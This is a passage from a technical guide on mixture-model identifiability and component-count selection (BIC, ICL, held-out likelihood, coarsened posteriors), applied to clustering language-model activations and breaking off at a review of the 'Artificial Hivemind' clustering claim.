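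Information alone can't guarantee this. Relabelling the strategies separately for each problem, so that $z = 1$ means bubble sort for one list and merge sort for the next, leaves the information unchanged, so only the penalty $A$ can rule it out. Surface features can even carry more information than strategies. Three equally likely strategies carry $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. If responses to each problem also fall into eight equally common length ranges, length carries $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective favours the strategies only if $A$ is at least 0.88 higher for length. The theory treats simplicity as an abstract quantity, so there is no way yet to compute that difference for a real network. Even defining the comparison requires knowing the true strategies in advance.

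## Check whether mixture components can be recovered from the data at all

The objective for fitting a mixture model measures how accurately the model describes the distribution of the activations. A good fit supports a claim about groups only if a different set of components would imply a different distribution. If two sets imply the same distribution, they fit every possible dataset equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. Whether this can happen depends mostly on what shapes the components may take.

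### Identifiable families

The standard definition comes from the statistician Henry Teicher. Take a family of distributions, such as all bell curves, and consider every finite mixture that one can build from it. The family is identifiable if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K'} \pi'_j\, p'_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

is only possible when the two sides have the same components with the same shares, perhaps in a different order. (Shares are positive and the components on each side all differ.) The exemption for order is what "up to relabelling" means. One can number four components in 24 ways without changing the density, so "component 3" means nothing outside a particular fit.

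Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, advise using only identifiable families for clustering. Their list includes Gaussians in any number of dimensions, which Yakowitz and Spragins proved identifiable in 1968, and the Cauchy, gamma and Weibull families. The uniform family is not identifiable, because a uniform distribution on [0, 2] is also an equal mixture of one on [0, 1] and one on [1, 2].

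Yakowitz and Spragins also found the exact condition, which *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates. A family is identifiable if and only if its members are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of finitely many of them is zero everywhere only when all the weights are zero. Linear independence is sufficient because, if two different mixtures had the same density, subtracting one from the other would give a sum that is zero everywhere but whose weights are not all zero.

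In one dimension, it's also easy to see why bell curves pass. Suppose some weighted sum of different bell curves were zero everywhere. Far enough to the right, the curve with the largest variance (or, in a tie, the largest mean) is many times higher than the rest. The others can't cancel it, so its weight must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that the remaining weights are zero too.

The word "finitely" matters because a Gaussian with variance 2 is exactly the average of infinitely many Gaussians with variance 1 whose centres are themselves normally distributed. A mixture of a few thousand narrow Gaussians can therefore approximate a broad one very closely, though never exactly.

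### Coins that one toss cannot tell apart

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, with heads probabilities of .3 and .7. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back. About half the tosses come up heads. The same would happen if the probabilities were .1 and .9, or if every coin were fair. Even a million draws can't distinguish between these bags, because we can only use them to estimate the overall frequency of heads.

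Tossing each coin twice separates these bags. Two heads come up in 29% of draws from the first bag, 41% from the second and 25% from the third. But if the shares are unknown too, different bags can still give the same results. A bag in which 80% of coins have a heads probability of .4 and 20% have .9 matches the .3 and .7 bag, since both give two heads 29% of the time and one head 42% of the time. A third toss separates them only slightly, with three heads in 18.5% of draws from the .3 and .7 bag and 19.7% from the other.

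In general, recovering $k$ components requires at least $2k - 1$ tosses per coin. With $n$ tosses there are $n + 1$ possible numbers of heads, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply $n$ free numbers. The mixture has $k$ heads probabilities and $k - 1$ free shares, which makes $2k - 1$ unknowns. Teicher proved that $2k - 1$ tosses are also sufficient. Four kinds of refusal would therefore need seven tosses per coin.

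*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) demonstrates the rule on simulated data, using 500 tosses in each case. With 100 coins tossed five times each, the estimates settled around the true heads probabilities of .27 and .82. With 250 coins tossed twice each, they spread along a long curve of combinations that fit equally well. A researcher who computes only one best fit would see a single point on that curve and might miss the problem.

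Even with Gaussian components, a related ambiguity arises when a researcher follows groups across conditions. In another example from *Mixtures of Experts Models*, two equally large groups have means of 2 and 1 in one condition, and 4 and −1 in the other. The data determine all four means, but not how to match them across conditions. The first group's mean may have risen by 2 while the second's fell by 2, or the first's may have fallen by 3 while the second's rose by 3. An auditor who fits two groups of refusals with a system prompt and two without it faces the same ambiguity, unless she follows the same requests through both conditions.

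### Components of any shape

The bell shape is an assumption, and it's tempting to drop it and let each component take whatever form the data suggest. This destroys uniqueness completely. Let $f$ be any density, and let $h$ be any function with values between −1 and 1 whose mean under $f$ is zero. Then

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(x)\,\big(1 + h(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(x)\,\big(1 - h(x)\big).$$

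Because $h$ stays between −1 and 1 and averages to zero, $f(1+h)$ and $f(1-h)$ are never negative and integrate to 1, so both are proper densities. Every $h$ therefore gives a different pair of equally common components with exactly the same mixture. If $f$ is a standard bell curve, setting $h$ to 1 on the right of zero and −1 on the left splits it into two halves, while $h(x) = \sin 5x$ splits it into two densities with alternating peaks. With activations, $h$ could be 1 wherever a linear read-out of request length is above its median and −1 elsewhere. The latent subclass probe had the same freedom, with $(1+h)/2$ as the probability of the first class.

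Knowing the number of components doesn't help, as Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*. Milder restrictions on shape can fail too. In their example, the data come from three Gaussian curves, but the model allows components of any shape whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Any two of the three curves can then count as a single component with two humps, so there are three equally valid descriptions of the data as two components. All three descriptions remain valid even if one curve is moved far away from the others.

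### Several measurements of the same item

One way to recover components of unknown shape is to measure each item several times, as with the coins. The measurements must be independent within each group, meaning that once we know an item's group, one measurement gives no information about another.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three such measurements. For measurement $j$, write a table with one row per group that lists the probability of each outcome in that group. Let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. With $r$ groups, the joint distribution determines the shares and all three tables, up to relabelling, if

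$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2r + 2.$$

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and two yes-or-no measurements each give "yes" for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Both give "yes" together for 34% of items. The frequencies would be the same if measurement 1 had rates of 95% and 5% and measurement 2 had rates of 70% and 30%. A third measurement with rates of 80% and 20% rules out this alternative. Every pair of measurements now gives "yes" together for 34% of items. To match that figure for measurements 1 and 3, measurement 3 would need rates of 70% and 30% under the alternative, but measurements 2 and 3 would then give "yes" together for only 29% of items. In Kruskal's terms, each table has two independent rows, and 2 + 2 + 2 just reaches the required 6. If "yes" on the third measurement were equally common in both groups, $I_3$ would be 1 and the condition would fail.

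Having at least as many free numbers in the data as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three groups and four yes-or-no measurements, where the data supply 15 free numbers for 14 unknowns and recovery is still impossible. They prove that for $r$ groups, $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no measurements (with the logarithm rounded up) are enough for almost all parameter values. That means five measurements for three or four groups and only 31 for 32,000. Three continuous measurements are enough under a mild condition, whatever the shapes of the components. These results assume that the number of groups is known.

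A related design draws items in sets, where all the items in a set are known to come from the same component. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that $2m - 1$ independent draws per set are enough to identify any mixture of $m$ components, whatever the components' shapes, and that $2m - 2$ are not always enough. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, lower the number to $(2m-1)/(k-1)$ if every $k$ of the components are linearly independent. Four components therefore require seven draws per set in the worst case and three in the best.

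### Layers, tokens and paraphrases as measurements

These theorems are about data in general, so we have to reason from how transformers work to judge whether a network could supply such measurements. Activations at different layers are easy to collect from a single run, but they are strongly dependent within a group because each layer only adds to the activation it receives. Among requests that the network refused as violent, for example, one that is about knives at layer 12 will still be about knives at layer 20. A mixture model that assumes independence would have to split the group into knives, poisons and so on to account for this dependence.

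Tokens have a similar problem. Allman and colleagues cover sequences in which the hidden group can change from one position to the next. With four hidden groups and four possible observations, three consecutive positions are enough to recover the parameters for almost all parameter values. However, this result assumes that each observation depends only on the hidden group at its own position, and attention violates that assumption by bringing information from earlier tokens directly into each activation.

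Paraphrases are more promising, because the network processes each one in a separate run. But three paraphrases of a question about picking locks all concern lock-picking, so they're roughly independent given the request but not given the kind of refusal. The groups they help to identify would be closer to individual requests than to kinds of refusal. Different requests known to share a reason for refusal would be better, as in Vandermeulen and Scott's design, but someone has to know which requests share a reason, which is already a weak form of labelling. An auditor can test any choice of measurements by checking on new requests whether the measurements still predict one another within each fitted group. If they do, she can't rely on the theorem.

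### Components that nearly overlap

All these results assume exact knowledge of the distribution, but a researcher has only a sample. An equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres at $-\delta$ and $\delta$ has the same mean, variance and skewness as a single bell curve with centre 0 and variance $1 + \delta^2$. The two distributions first differ in their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 0 for the single curve and $-2\delta^4/(1+\delta^2)^2$ for the mixture.

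The standard error of this quantity in a sample of $n$ points is roughly $\sqrt{24/n}$. For a difference of two standard errors, we need about 60 points if the centres are four standard deviations apart. We need about 15,000 if they are one standard deviation apart and about two million if they are half a standard deviation apart, even though the components are identifiable in all three cases.

For more general settings, Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, find that the error shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for well-behaved families when the number of components is correct. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) gives a worst-case rate of $n^{-1/(4(m-m_0)+2)}$ when one fits $m$ components and the truth is close to a mixture of only $m_0$. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation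 under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) cites a worst-case rate of $n^{-1/(4K)}$ for $K$ one-dimensional Gaussians with a shared but unknown variance and no minimum distance between them. For four fitted components, the rates are as follows.

| Situation | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Four clearly distinct components | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Truth close to a mixture of three | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
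| Truth close to a single component | $n^{-1/14}$ | 16,384 times |
| Gaussians with unknown shared variance, at any distance | $n^{-1/16}$ | 65,536 times |

For any fixed mixture, some methods have an error that eventually shrinks at the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but the sample size needed to reach that rate grows without bound as the components get closer together. Ho and Nguyen show that when each Gaussian has its own centre and covariance, as is typical in fits to activations, the rate gets worse quickly with each component beyond the true number.

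High dimension can make components easier to recover. If two groups differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent coordinates, their centres are 6.4 standard deviations apart. Real activations have correlated coordinates, so the actual distance could be much smaller. Having many components makes recovery harder. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (2017) proves that when $k$ round Gaussians have random centres in a space of roughly $\log k$ dimensions, a different set of centres almost always exists that gives nearly the same density. This holds even when the distances between centres are of the order of $\sqrt{\log k}$. The result doesn't specify the constants, so it gives no threshold for a particular network.

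### The mixture of factor analyzers

The mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B are a good test of what these results mean in practice. Their model, the mixture of factor analyzers, generates an activation by picking a component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then computing

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

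Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of a region, the columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the region's own ten directions of variation, and the entries of $z$ measure how far an activation lies along each. The shared noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across coordinates, with variances $\Psi$, so each component is a Gaussian with covariance $W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. For Llama, each component's centre and ten loadings take about 45,000 numbers.

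They fitted twelve such mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components at two layers of each model. Each fit used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text, or about 3,100 activations per component in the largest mixtures. They placed the initial centres by k-means clustering on four million activations, then increased the likelihood by gradient descent. When they compared this with starting from fully random centres, the random start often led to a worse likelihood, and the final centres were on average 72 units apart, compared with 108 after k-means. So training may not find the components even if the distribution determines them.

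If the activations follow such a mixture, the theorem for Gaussians applies, and the distribution determines every component's share, centre and covariance, up to relabelling. With ten loadings and thousands of coordinates, there is then ordinarily only one way to split each covariance into $W_k W_k^\top$ and noise, which determines the subspace that the loadings span.

The data still do not determine the individual loadings. For any rotation $Q$, $(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k W_k^\top$, so rotated loadings fit equally well. Suppose a region has two loadings, (2, 0) and (0, 1), ignoring the other coordinates. Applying a 45-degree rotation $Q$ gives (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), and both pairs imply variances of 4 and 1 with no correlation. If the first coordinate tracked a film's genre and the second its age, each new loading would mix the two.

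Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the subspace as the meaningful unit. But they also label individual loadings as semantic or syntactic and report how the proportions change with the number of components. Those proportions depend partly on which rotation training happened to produce. An auditor who needs specific axes could use the directions of greatest variance within the subspace, which are unique unless two variances are equal, though choosing them is still a convention. Being able to interpret an axis isn't evidence that it is unique, as Joshi and colleagues point out for SAE features.

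Their main interpretability test avoids the problem because it uses each activation's nearest neighbours within the subspace, and rotation doesn't change distances. Weighted by size, 96% of the mixture's contributions to an activation were interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because graduate students judged whether an activation's neighbours in the region shared a concept, whereas for SAEs a language model checked whether an existing description of each direction fitted the text.

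Other evaluations measured how useful the mixtures are. With 32,000 components, their reconstruction error was lower than the SAE's at two of the four layers and higher at the other two. On Gemma, the median score for changing the generated text as intended was about twice as high when pushing activations towards a component's centre as when using SAE directions. Prompting the model worked better than both.

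The researchers also fitted smaller mixtures for two benchmarks that test whether a method can locate a variable in the network and change it. On Gemma, the mixtures reached 85.7% accuracy for the continent a city belongs to, compared with 71.7% for SAEs and 84.2% for the best supervised method. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixtures reached 80.2%, SAEs 64.9% and the best supervised method 92.0%.

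Good scores on such tests don't show that the regions exist. On the geographical tasks, a single factor analyzer, which has no regions, scored as well as the mixture. So did a version of the mixture that used only the centres of the regions and ignored variation inside them, so two nearly opposite descriptions of the activations were equally useful. The multiple-choice task gives better evidence for local structure, since the single factor analyzer reached only 35.0% on Gemma. Even there, a different division into regions might have done just as well.

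### If the regions are not Gaussian

Whether the centres and covariances are unique depends on the Gaussian assumption, which is unlikely to hold exactly. Suppose one region is a ring, with activations spread evenly around a circle, and we fit eight Gaussians to it. The fitted Gaussians will be spaced around the ring. Rotating all eight by any angle gives a different set of centres with exactly the same expected fit, so there is no unique best answer, even though Gaussians are an identifiable family. None of the eight corresponds to a separate group in the data, and with more data we would fit even more of them, as the result of Cai and colleagues on the number of components implies.

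Something similar may be happening in the language models. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 components from their mixtures of 8,000 with each component's three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the components, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. They conclude that a concept such as emotion often covers several neighbouring Gaussians, and suggest that adding components may mainly split broad concepts further.

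Aragam and colleagues deliberately fit far too many Gaussians and then cluster them into $K$ groups, each of which may have almost any shape. They prove that this recovers the true components if these are regular enough and overlap little enough. It would merge the beads into one ring, provided that other regions are far enough away. But the researcher has to supply $K$, and if the activations form a continuum, the merged groups would be as arbitrary as the original Gaussians.

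## Choose the number of components

Researchers usually choose the number of components, $K$, from the data by fitting models with several values of $K$ and comparing them. A larger $K$ never lowers the best achievable likelihood, because an extra component can copy an existing one. Researchers therefore need a rule for how much the likelihood must improve to justify another component.

Let $g$ be the average gain per data point in the model's log density, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the data come from two equally common Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres two standard deviations apart, fitting two Gaussians instead of one gives a $g$ of about 0.01. Now suppose the data come from a single group that is slightly lopsided, with a skewness of 0.11 (a Gaussian has 0). The lopsidedness would be hard to see in a histogram, but fitting two Gaussians instead of one still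 gives a $g$ of about 0.001.

The extra component represents a real group in the overlapping pair, but only corrects the shape fitted to the lopsided group. We can't distinguish these cases by the size of the gain, because two real groups with centres just one standard deviation apart give a gain below 0.0002 nats, which is less than the gain for the lopsided group.

### The likelihood-ratio test

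The classical approach tests whether $K+1$ components fit better than $K$ by more than would be expected by chance. The test statistic is twice the total gain, $2ng$, for $n$ data points. In ordinary problems, if the smaller model is true, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With three extra parameters, it exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time.

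This fails for mixtures. Suppose the data really come from one standard bell curve and we fit

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1) + \pi\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

The fit is exactly right when $\pi = 0$, for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, for any $\pi$. The extra parameters therefore have no single true values for their estimates to converge to, and $\pi = 0$ is at the edge of $\pi$'s range. The standard derivation of the statistic's distribution rules out both conditions, so the distribution remains unknown, as Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) explain in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*.

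A researcher can instead estimate the statistic's distribution by simulation. In a procedure McLachlan proposed in 1987, the researcher fits $K$ components, draws many artificial datasets from that fit, and computes the statistic for each. If the real statistic is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the test rejects $K$ components. The result is somewhat biased because the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data. Correcting the bias requires a second layer of simulation inside the first, which Celeux and colleagues call extremely computer-intensive.

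The larger problem is that an auditor learns little from a rejection. If the test rejects four components, she learns only that the activations don't come from four Gaussians, which she probably believed already. With enough data, the lopsided group would also fail a test for one component.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each parameter:

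$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\,\ell_K + v_K \ln n,$$

where $\ell_K$ is the log-likelihood of the best fit and $v_K$ the number of free parameters. The researcher picks the $K$ with the lowest value. In one dimension, a second Gaussian costs three parameters (a centre, a variance and a share), so BIC favours it when

$$2ng > 3 \ln n.$$

For the lopsided group, with $g = 0.001$, this holds from about 14,400 data points. With a gain of 0.0001, it holds from about 182,000. The left side grows in proportion to $n$ and the right side only with $\log n$, so any fixed gain, however small, will meet the condition with enough data.

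Studies of activations often have far more data than this, because every token supplies a data point. With the 100 million that Shafran and colleagues used, BIC would favour a second Gaussian in one dimension if it raised the log-likelihood by 0.0000003 nats per data point. Their components have many more parameters, about 45,000 each for Llama, so an extra one would have to raise the total log-likelihood by about 410,000 nats. But if it covered an average share of the data in a mixture of 8,000, it would describe 12,500 activations, and each would need to gain only 33 nats, or 0.008 nats for each of its 4,096 coordinates. An extra component could easily gain that much by compensating for small errors in the assumed shape.

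With less data, the penalty can dominate instead. If the auditor with 5,000 refused requests gives each component an unrestricted covariance in 4,096 dimensions, BIC requires a log-likelihood gain of about 7,000 nats per request to add a second component, and she will probably end up with one group. If she first reduces the activations to 20 dimensions, the required gain falls to 0.2 nats. The number of "kinds of refusal" then depends heavily on a preprocessing choice, much as the class count in latent subclass learning depended on its penalties.

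BIC takes little computation and is consistent, meaning that with enough data it selects the true number of components, if the true distribution is among the candidates and the component densities are bounded. Densities are bounded for Gaussians that share a covariance matrix, but an unrestricted Gaussian can shrink onto a single data point and make the likelihood infinite. On real data, Celeux and colleagues report that BIC has a strong tendency to choose a large number of components, or even the highest number considered. Akaike's criterion, which replaces $\ln n$ with 2, overestimates the number even more.

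They also describe a way to set the size of the penalty from the data. For large $K$, the log-likelihood often rises along a straight line as parameters are added. The slope of that line shows how much each uninformative parameter raises the log-likelihood, and the method sets the penalty per parameter to twice that amount. It tends to choose fewer components than BIC. It assumes that the misfit has stopped shrinking by the largest $K$ tried, which the researcher can check on a plot.

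### Integrated completed likelihood

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a charge for ambiguity, measured by the entropy of each point's posterior probabilities. A point with probabilities 0.66 and 0.34 has an entropy of 0.64 nats, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.06. ICL adds twice the total entropy to BIC. If the average entropy is $e$, a second Gaussian in one dimension has to satisfy

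$$2n(g - e) > 3 \ln n.$$

More data no longer favors an extra component if it improves the fit by less than the ambiguity it creates. The lopsided group stays one group at any sample size because the two Gaussians that fit it best overlap almost completely.

Celeux and colleagues illustrate this with the duration of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser and the wait after each one. The plot has two obvious clusters. A model with three components scores slightly better on BIC, with the third apparently modelling a departure from normality in one of the clusters, but a model with two scores clearly better on ICL.

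The same penalty also removes real groups. For the two overlapping bell curves, $g$ is about 0.01 and $e$ about 0.36, so ICL never finds the second one, while BIC would find it from roughly 1,000 data points. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) proves that ICL targets something other than the ordinary likelihood. It does not consider ICL's failure to find the true number of components a drawback, since the useful number of classes may differ from the number of components that produced the data. That position is reasonable for a summary claim but less helpful for a distribution claim.

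### Held-out likelihood

Another option is to fit on one part of the data and compute the likelihood of the rest. This needs no theory about penalties and directly tests whether extra groups describe new activations better. All tokens from a document should go on the same side of the split, since activations from one text resemble each other.

Held-out likelihood does not protect against choosing too many components. As a rule of thumb, estimating $p$ extra parameters from $n$ points lowers the log-likelihood of each new point by about $p/(2n)$ nats. A second Gaussian therefore raises held-out likelihood once its per-point gain $g$ exceeds $1.5/n$, a much lower threshold than BIC's.

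| Rule | Data needed to favour two Gaussians: two overlapping groups | Data needed: one lopsided group |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | about 150 | about 1,500 |
| BIC | about 1,000 | about 14,400 |
| ICL | never favours them | never favours them |

*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the goal of prediction. If no finite mixture in the family matches the data exactly, adding components keeps improving the predictions, so a method that selects for better predictions will keep adding them.

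### A posterior over the count

A Bayesian gives each possible count a prior probability and updates it on the data. The update requires the marginal likelihood for each $K$, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the parameters. The result is a probability for each count, such as 60% for four components and 30% for five, which shows how uncertain the choice is. In large samples, the log of the marginal likelihood is roughly $\ell_K - \tfrac{1}{2} v_K \ln n$, or minus half of BIC, so this approach and BIC usually have the same strengths and faults.

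On small datasets, the prior can decide the result. For a standard set of enzyme measurements, Celeux and colleagues find log marginal likelihoods of −74.2 for three components and −74.3 for four, which is nearly a tie. Adding a prior that favours fewer components raises the odds of three over four to about 4.5 to 1. Their four-component fits also depend on the prior for the shares. One prior splits the largest component, with a share of 61%, into two with shares of 38% and 23%. Another leaves it whole and adds a component with a share of 1.2%. Both fits produce almost the same curve as the three-component fit.

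Computation is a further obstacle, because the simulation methods that Celeux and colleagues compare have to cover all $K!$ equivalent labellings of the components. Celeux and colleagues put the practical limit at around six components.

### When the assumed shape is slightly wrong

Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior settles on the true count if the components have exactly the assumed shape. Cai and colleagues proved that this breaks down completely if they don't. Write $\Pi(k \mid X_{1:N})$ for the posterior probability of $k$ components after $N$ data points. Then for every finite $k$,

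$$\Pi(k \mid X_{1:N}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

If the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any given number of components goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The theorem applies to a distribution that no finite mixture of the assumed family reproduces exactly, but that such mixtures can approximate arbitrarily closely. The prior must give some probability to mixtures at every level of closeness. The family must be identifiable, and small changes in the parameters must make only small changes to a component. If a component's parameters approach infinity or the edge of their range, the component must become either infinitely flat or infinitely concentrated. Gaussians with any centre and covariance meet these requirements for the family.

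The proof has two steps. The first uses a theorem by Schwartz to show that, as data accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on mixtures very close to the true distribution. The second shows that, for any given $k$, mixtures with at most $k$ components can't get arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a sequence of such mixtures did approach the true distribution. If their parameters stay bounded, a subsequence converges to a mixture that also has at most $k$ components. This limit would have to be the true distribution, which we assumed is not such a mixture. If instead the parameters of a component diverge while its weight doesn't shrink to zero, that component flattens out or collapses, so the sequence can't approach a true distribution that does neither. Some region around the true distribution therefore contains no mixture with $k$ or fewer components, and the posterior eventually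 puts nearly all its probability in that region.

Researchers often set a maximum number of components. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum. In one experiment, they allowed at most six components. The posterior concentrated on six when the data came from two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and on two when the data came from two Gaussians.

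Their other simulations used between 50 and 10,000 data points and set no maximum number of components. For data from one or two Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on the correct number. For data from one or two Laplace distributions, it moved to higher numbers as the sample grew. The same happened when they replaced 1% of the data from two Gaussians with draws from a Laplace distribution. A third component would be reasonable there, since the Laplace distribution was centred on 0 and the Gaussians on 5 and 10, but the posterior moved past three.

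They also analysed two sets of gene-expression data. The first covered 558 genes in 3,008 mouse brain cells. The posterior matched the known number of cell types when they used only 100 of the cells, but exceeded it when they used more. The second covered 1,543 genes in 203 samples of human lung tissue, and the posterior again matched the known number on the smallest subsets and exceeded it on larger ones. At any one sample size the posterior looked concentrated, so a researcher who analysed the data only once would have had no warning that the result depended on the sample size.

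An auditor can check for this by refitting on random subsets of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 requests. If the number of components keeps rising, it partly reflects how much data she collected. The additional groups may still be real, because a group that makes up 1% of requests has only about five members in a sample of 500.

### How much this matters in practice

The theorem describes the limit of infinite data and doesn't specify how fast the count grows. To examine this, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four groups in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022). One group had correlated coordinates, which the Gaussians they fitted couldn't represent. When they condensed the posterior into a single best grouping, the most dependable method usually gave seven groups. In the example they plot,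 four components together cover the correlated group, which accounts for the three extra.

That error is fairly harmless, because an analyst could still recognise the other three groups. But the posteriors in these simulations often concentrated sharply on one number, which differed between datasets from the same source. High confidence in a count therefore doesn't mean a fresh sample would give the same count.

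Chaumeny and colleagues also reanalysed the mouse brain data, using 3,005 cells, seven known cell types and only the ten most variable genes. The most probable number of components was eight when the model allowed unrestricted covariances. It was 16 or 18, depending on the prior, when the model assumed uncorrelated coordinates within each component, and the extra groups mostly subdivided the eight. They conclude that results are often still interpretable despite considerable overcounting.

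Agreement with the known cell types was less encouraging. Chaumeny and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was at most 0.38 with eight groups and 0.33 to 0.35 with 16 or 18. So the model that came within one of the right number of groups still sorted many cells wrongly, and doubling the number of groups hardly changed the agreement. That seems a bigger concern than the count for an auditor who wants to name the groups. Chaumeny and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only restricted Gaussians, not data from an entirely different family.

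### Merging overlapping components

If the extra components mostly subdivide real groups, we can merge them, as Aragam and colleagues do, but with a rule that also determines how many groups remain. On the geyser data, merging the two Gaussians that cover one cluster would keep BIC's better fit and give ICL's count of two.

One rule is to join components when the density does not dip between them. This works for the lopsided group, but it would also join the two overlapping bell curves, because an equal mixture of two such curves has a single peak until their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Chaumeny and colleagues mention another method, which merges small extra components and provably recovers the true number. However, it requires a theoretical convergence rate for the model.

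### Counting at a stated tolerance

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, change the question that the posterior answers. Instead of assuming that the model produced the observed data exactly, they assume that it produced data close to them. In practice, this comes down to raising the likelihood to a power:

$$\text{likelihood}^{\,\zeta_n}, \qquad \zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}.$$

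The posterior then behaves as if there were never more than $\alpha$ data points. With $\alpha = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the power is 1/101, so the 10,000 data points count as about 99.

They tested this on samples of up to 10,000 points from two lopsided groups. The ordinary posterior shifted toward more components as the sample grew, while the coarsened one with $\alpha = 100$ strongly supported two throughout. They also analysed the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, which form three or four large groups in a histogram. Values of $\alpha$ between about 100 and 500 gave components that matched these groups, while the ordinary posterior split most of them into small pieces.

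The tolerance can also make the method miss real groups. In the one-dimensional examples, if $\alpha = 100$ replaces $n$ in the BIC formula, a second Gaussian needs a gain of about 0.07 nats, so the method misses the two overlapping groups. With $\alpha = 2{,}000$, it needs about 0.006 nats, and the method correctly separates the overlapping groups and keeps the lopsided one whole. But no value of $\alpha$ could separate two groups one standard deviation apart and still keep the lopsided group whole. Miller and Dunson had no method for learning $\alpha$ from the data, so the researcher has to judge how far real groups may depart from the assumed shape.

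Li and colleagues apply a tolerance to each component separately. They compare every fitted component with the data assigned to it and compute a discrepancy $D_k$, which measures how badly the assumed shape fits. For a tolerance $\rho$, the loss is

$$R^\rho(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, D_k - \rho),$$

and the method selects the smallest $K$ with the lowest loss. Suppose a single component has a discrepancy of 0.80, two components have 0.30 and 0.02, and three have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. At a tolerance of 0.05, three components have zero loss and two have a loss of 0.25, so the answer is three. From a tolerance of 0.30 upwards, two components also have zero loss, so the answer is two. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the first count that stays best over a wide range of tolerances. An auditor could report the whole pattern: three groups for tolerances between 0.03 and 0.30, two between 0.30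 and 0.80.

In their simulations with lopsided groups in two or three dimensions, this method gave the wrong number of groups in 18% of datasets, against at least 40% for three common rules based on distances between points. On 80 sets of mouse cells with known types, its median error was two types too many with one measure of discrepancy and one too few with another. But on six test sets of blood-cell measurements, a simple old rule that looks for a bend in the curve of within-group distances did best overall. On one of those sets, the old rule scored 0.91 for agreement with manual labels, against 0.63 for this method.

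Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the true number of components if the researcher knows how badly the true components fit the assumed shape, and if every model with fewer components fits clearly worse. Neither condition is easy to establish for activations. Discrepancies are also harder to estimate in many dimensions. Their high-dimensional simulation had 25 dimensions, so an auditor would probably have to reduce the dimension of the activations first.

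### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its two clusters

A recent dispute about language models depended on a count of this kind. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models converge on the same few ideas, a pattern they called an Artificial Hivemind. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", and the responses reportedly formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

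Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 50 responses from each of 15 newer models on each of 12 topics, including time, for a total of 9,000. They converted each response into a vector with an embedding model, then used three kinds of clustering method to choose the number of clusters. The first fits a mixture of distributions on a sphere and selects the count with BIC. The second, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions. The third uses a gap in the spectrum of a graph that links similar responses. The team also ran these methods on 2,150 responses to the time prompt from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

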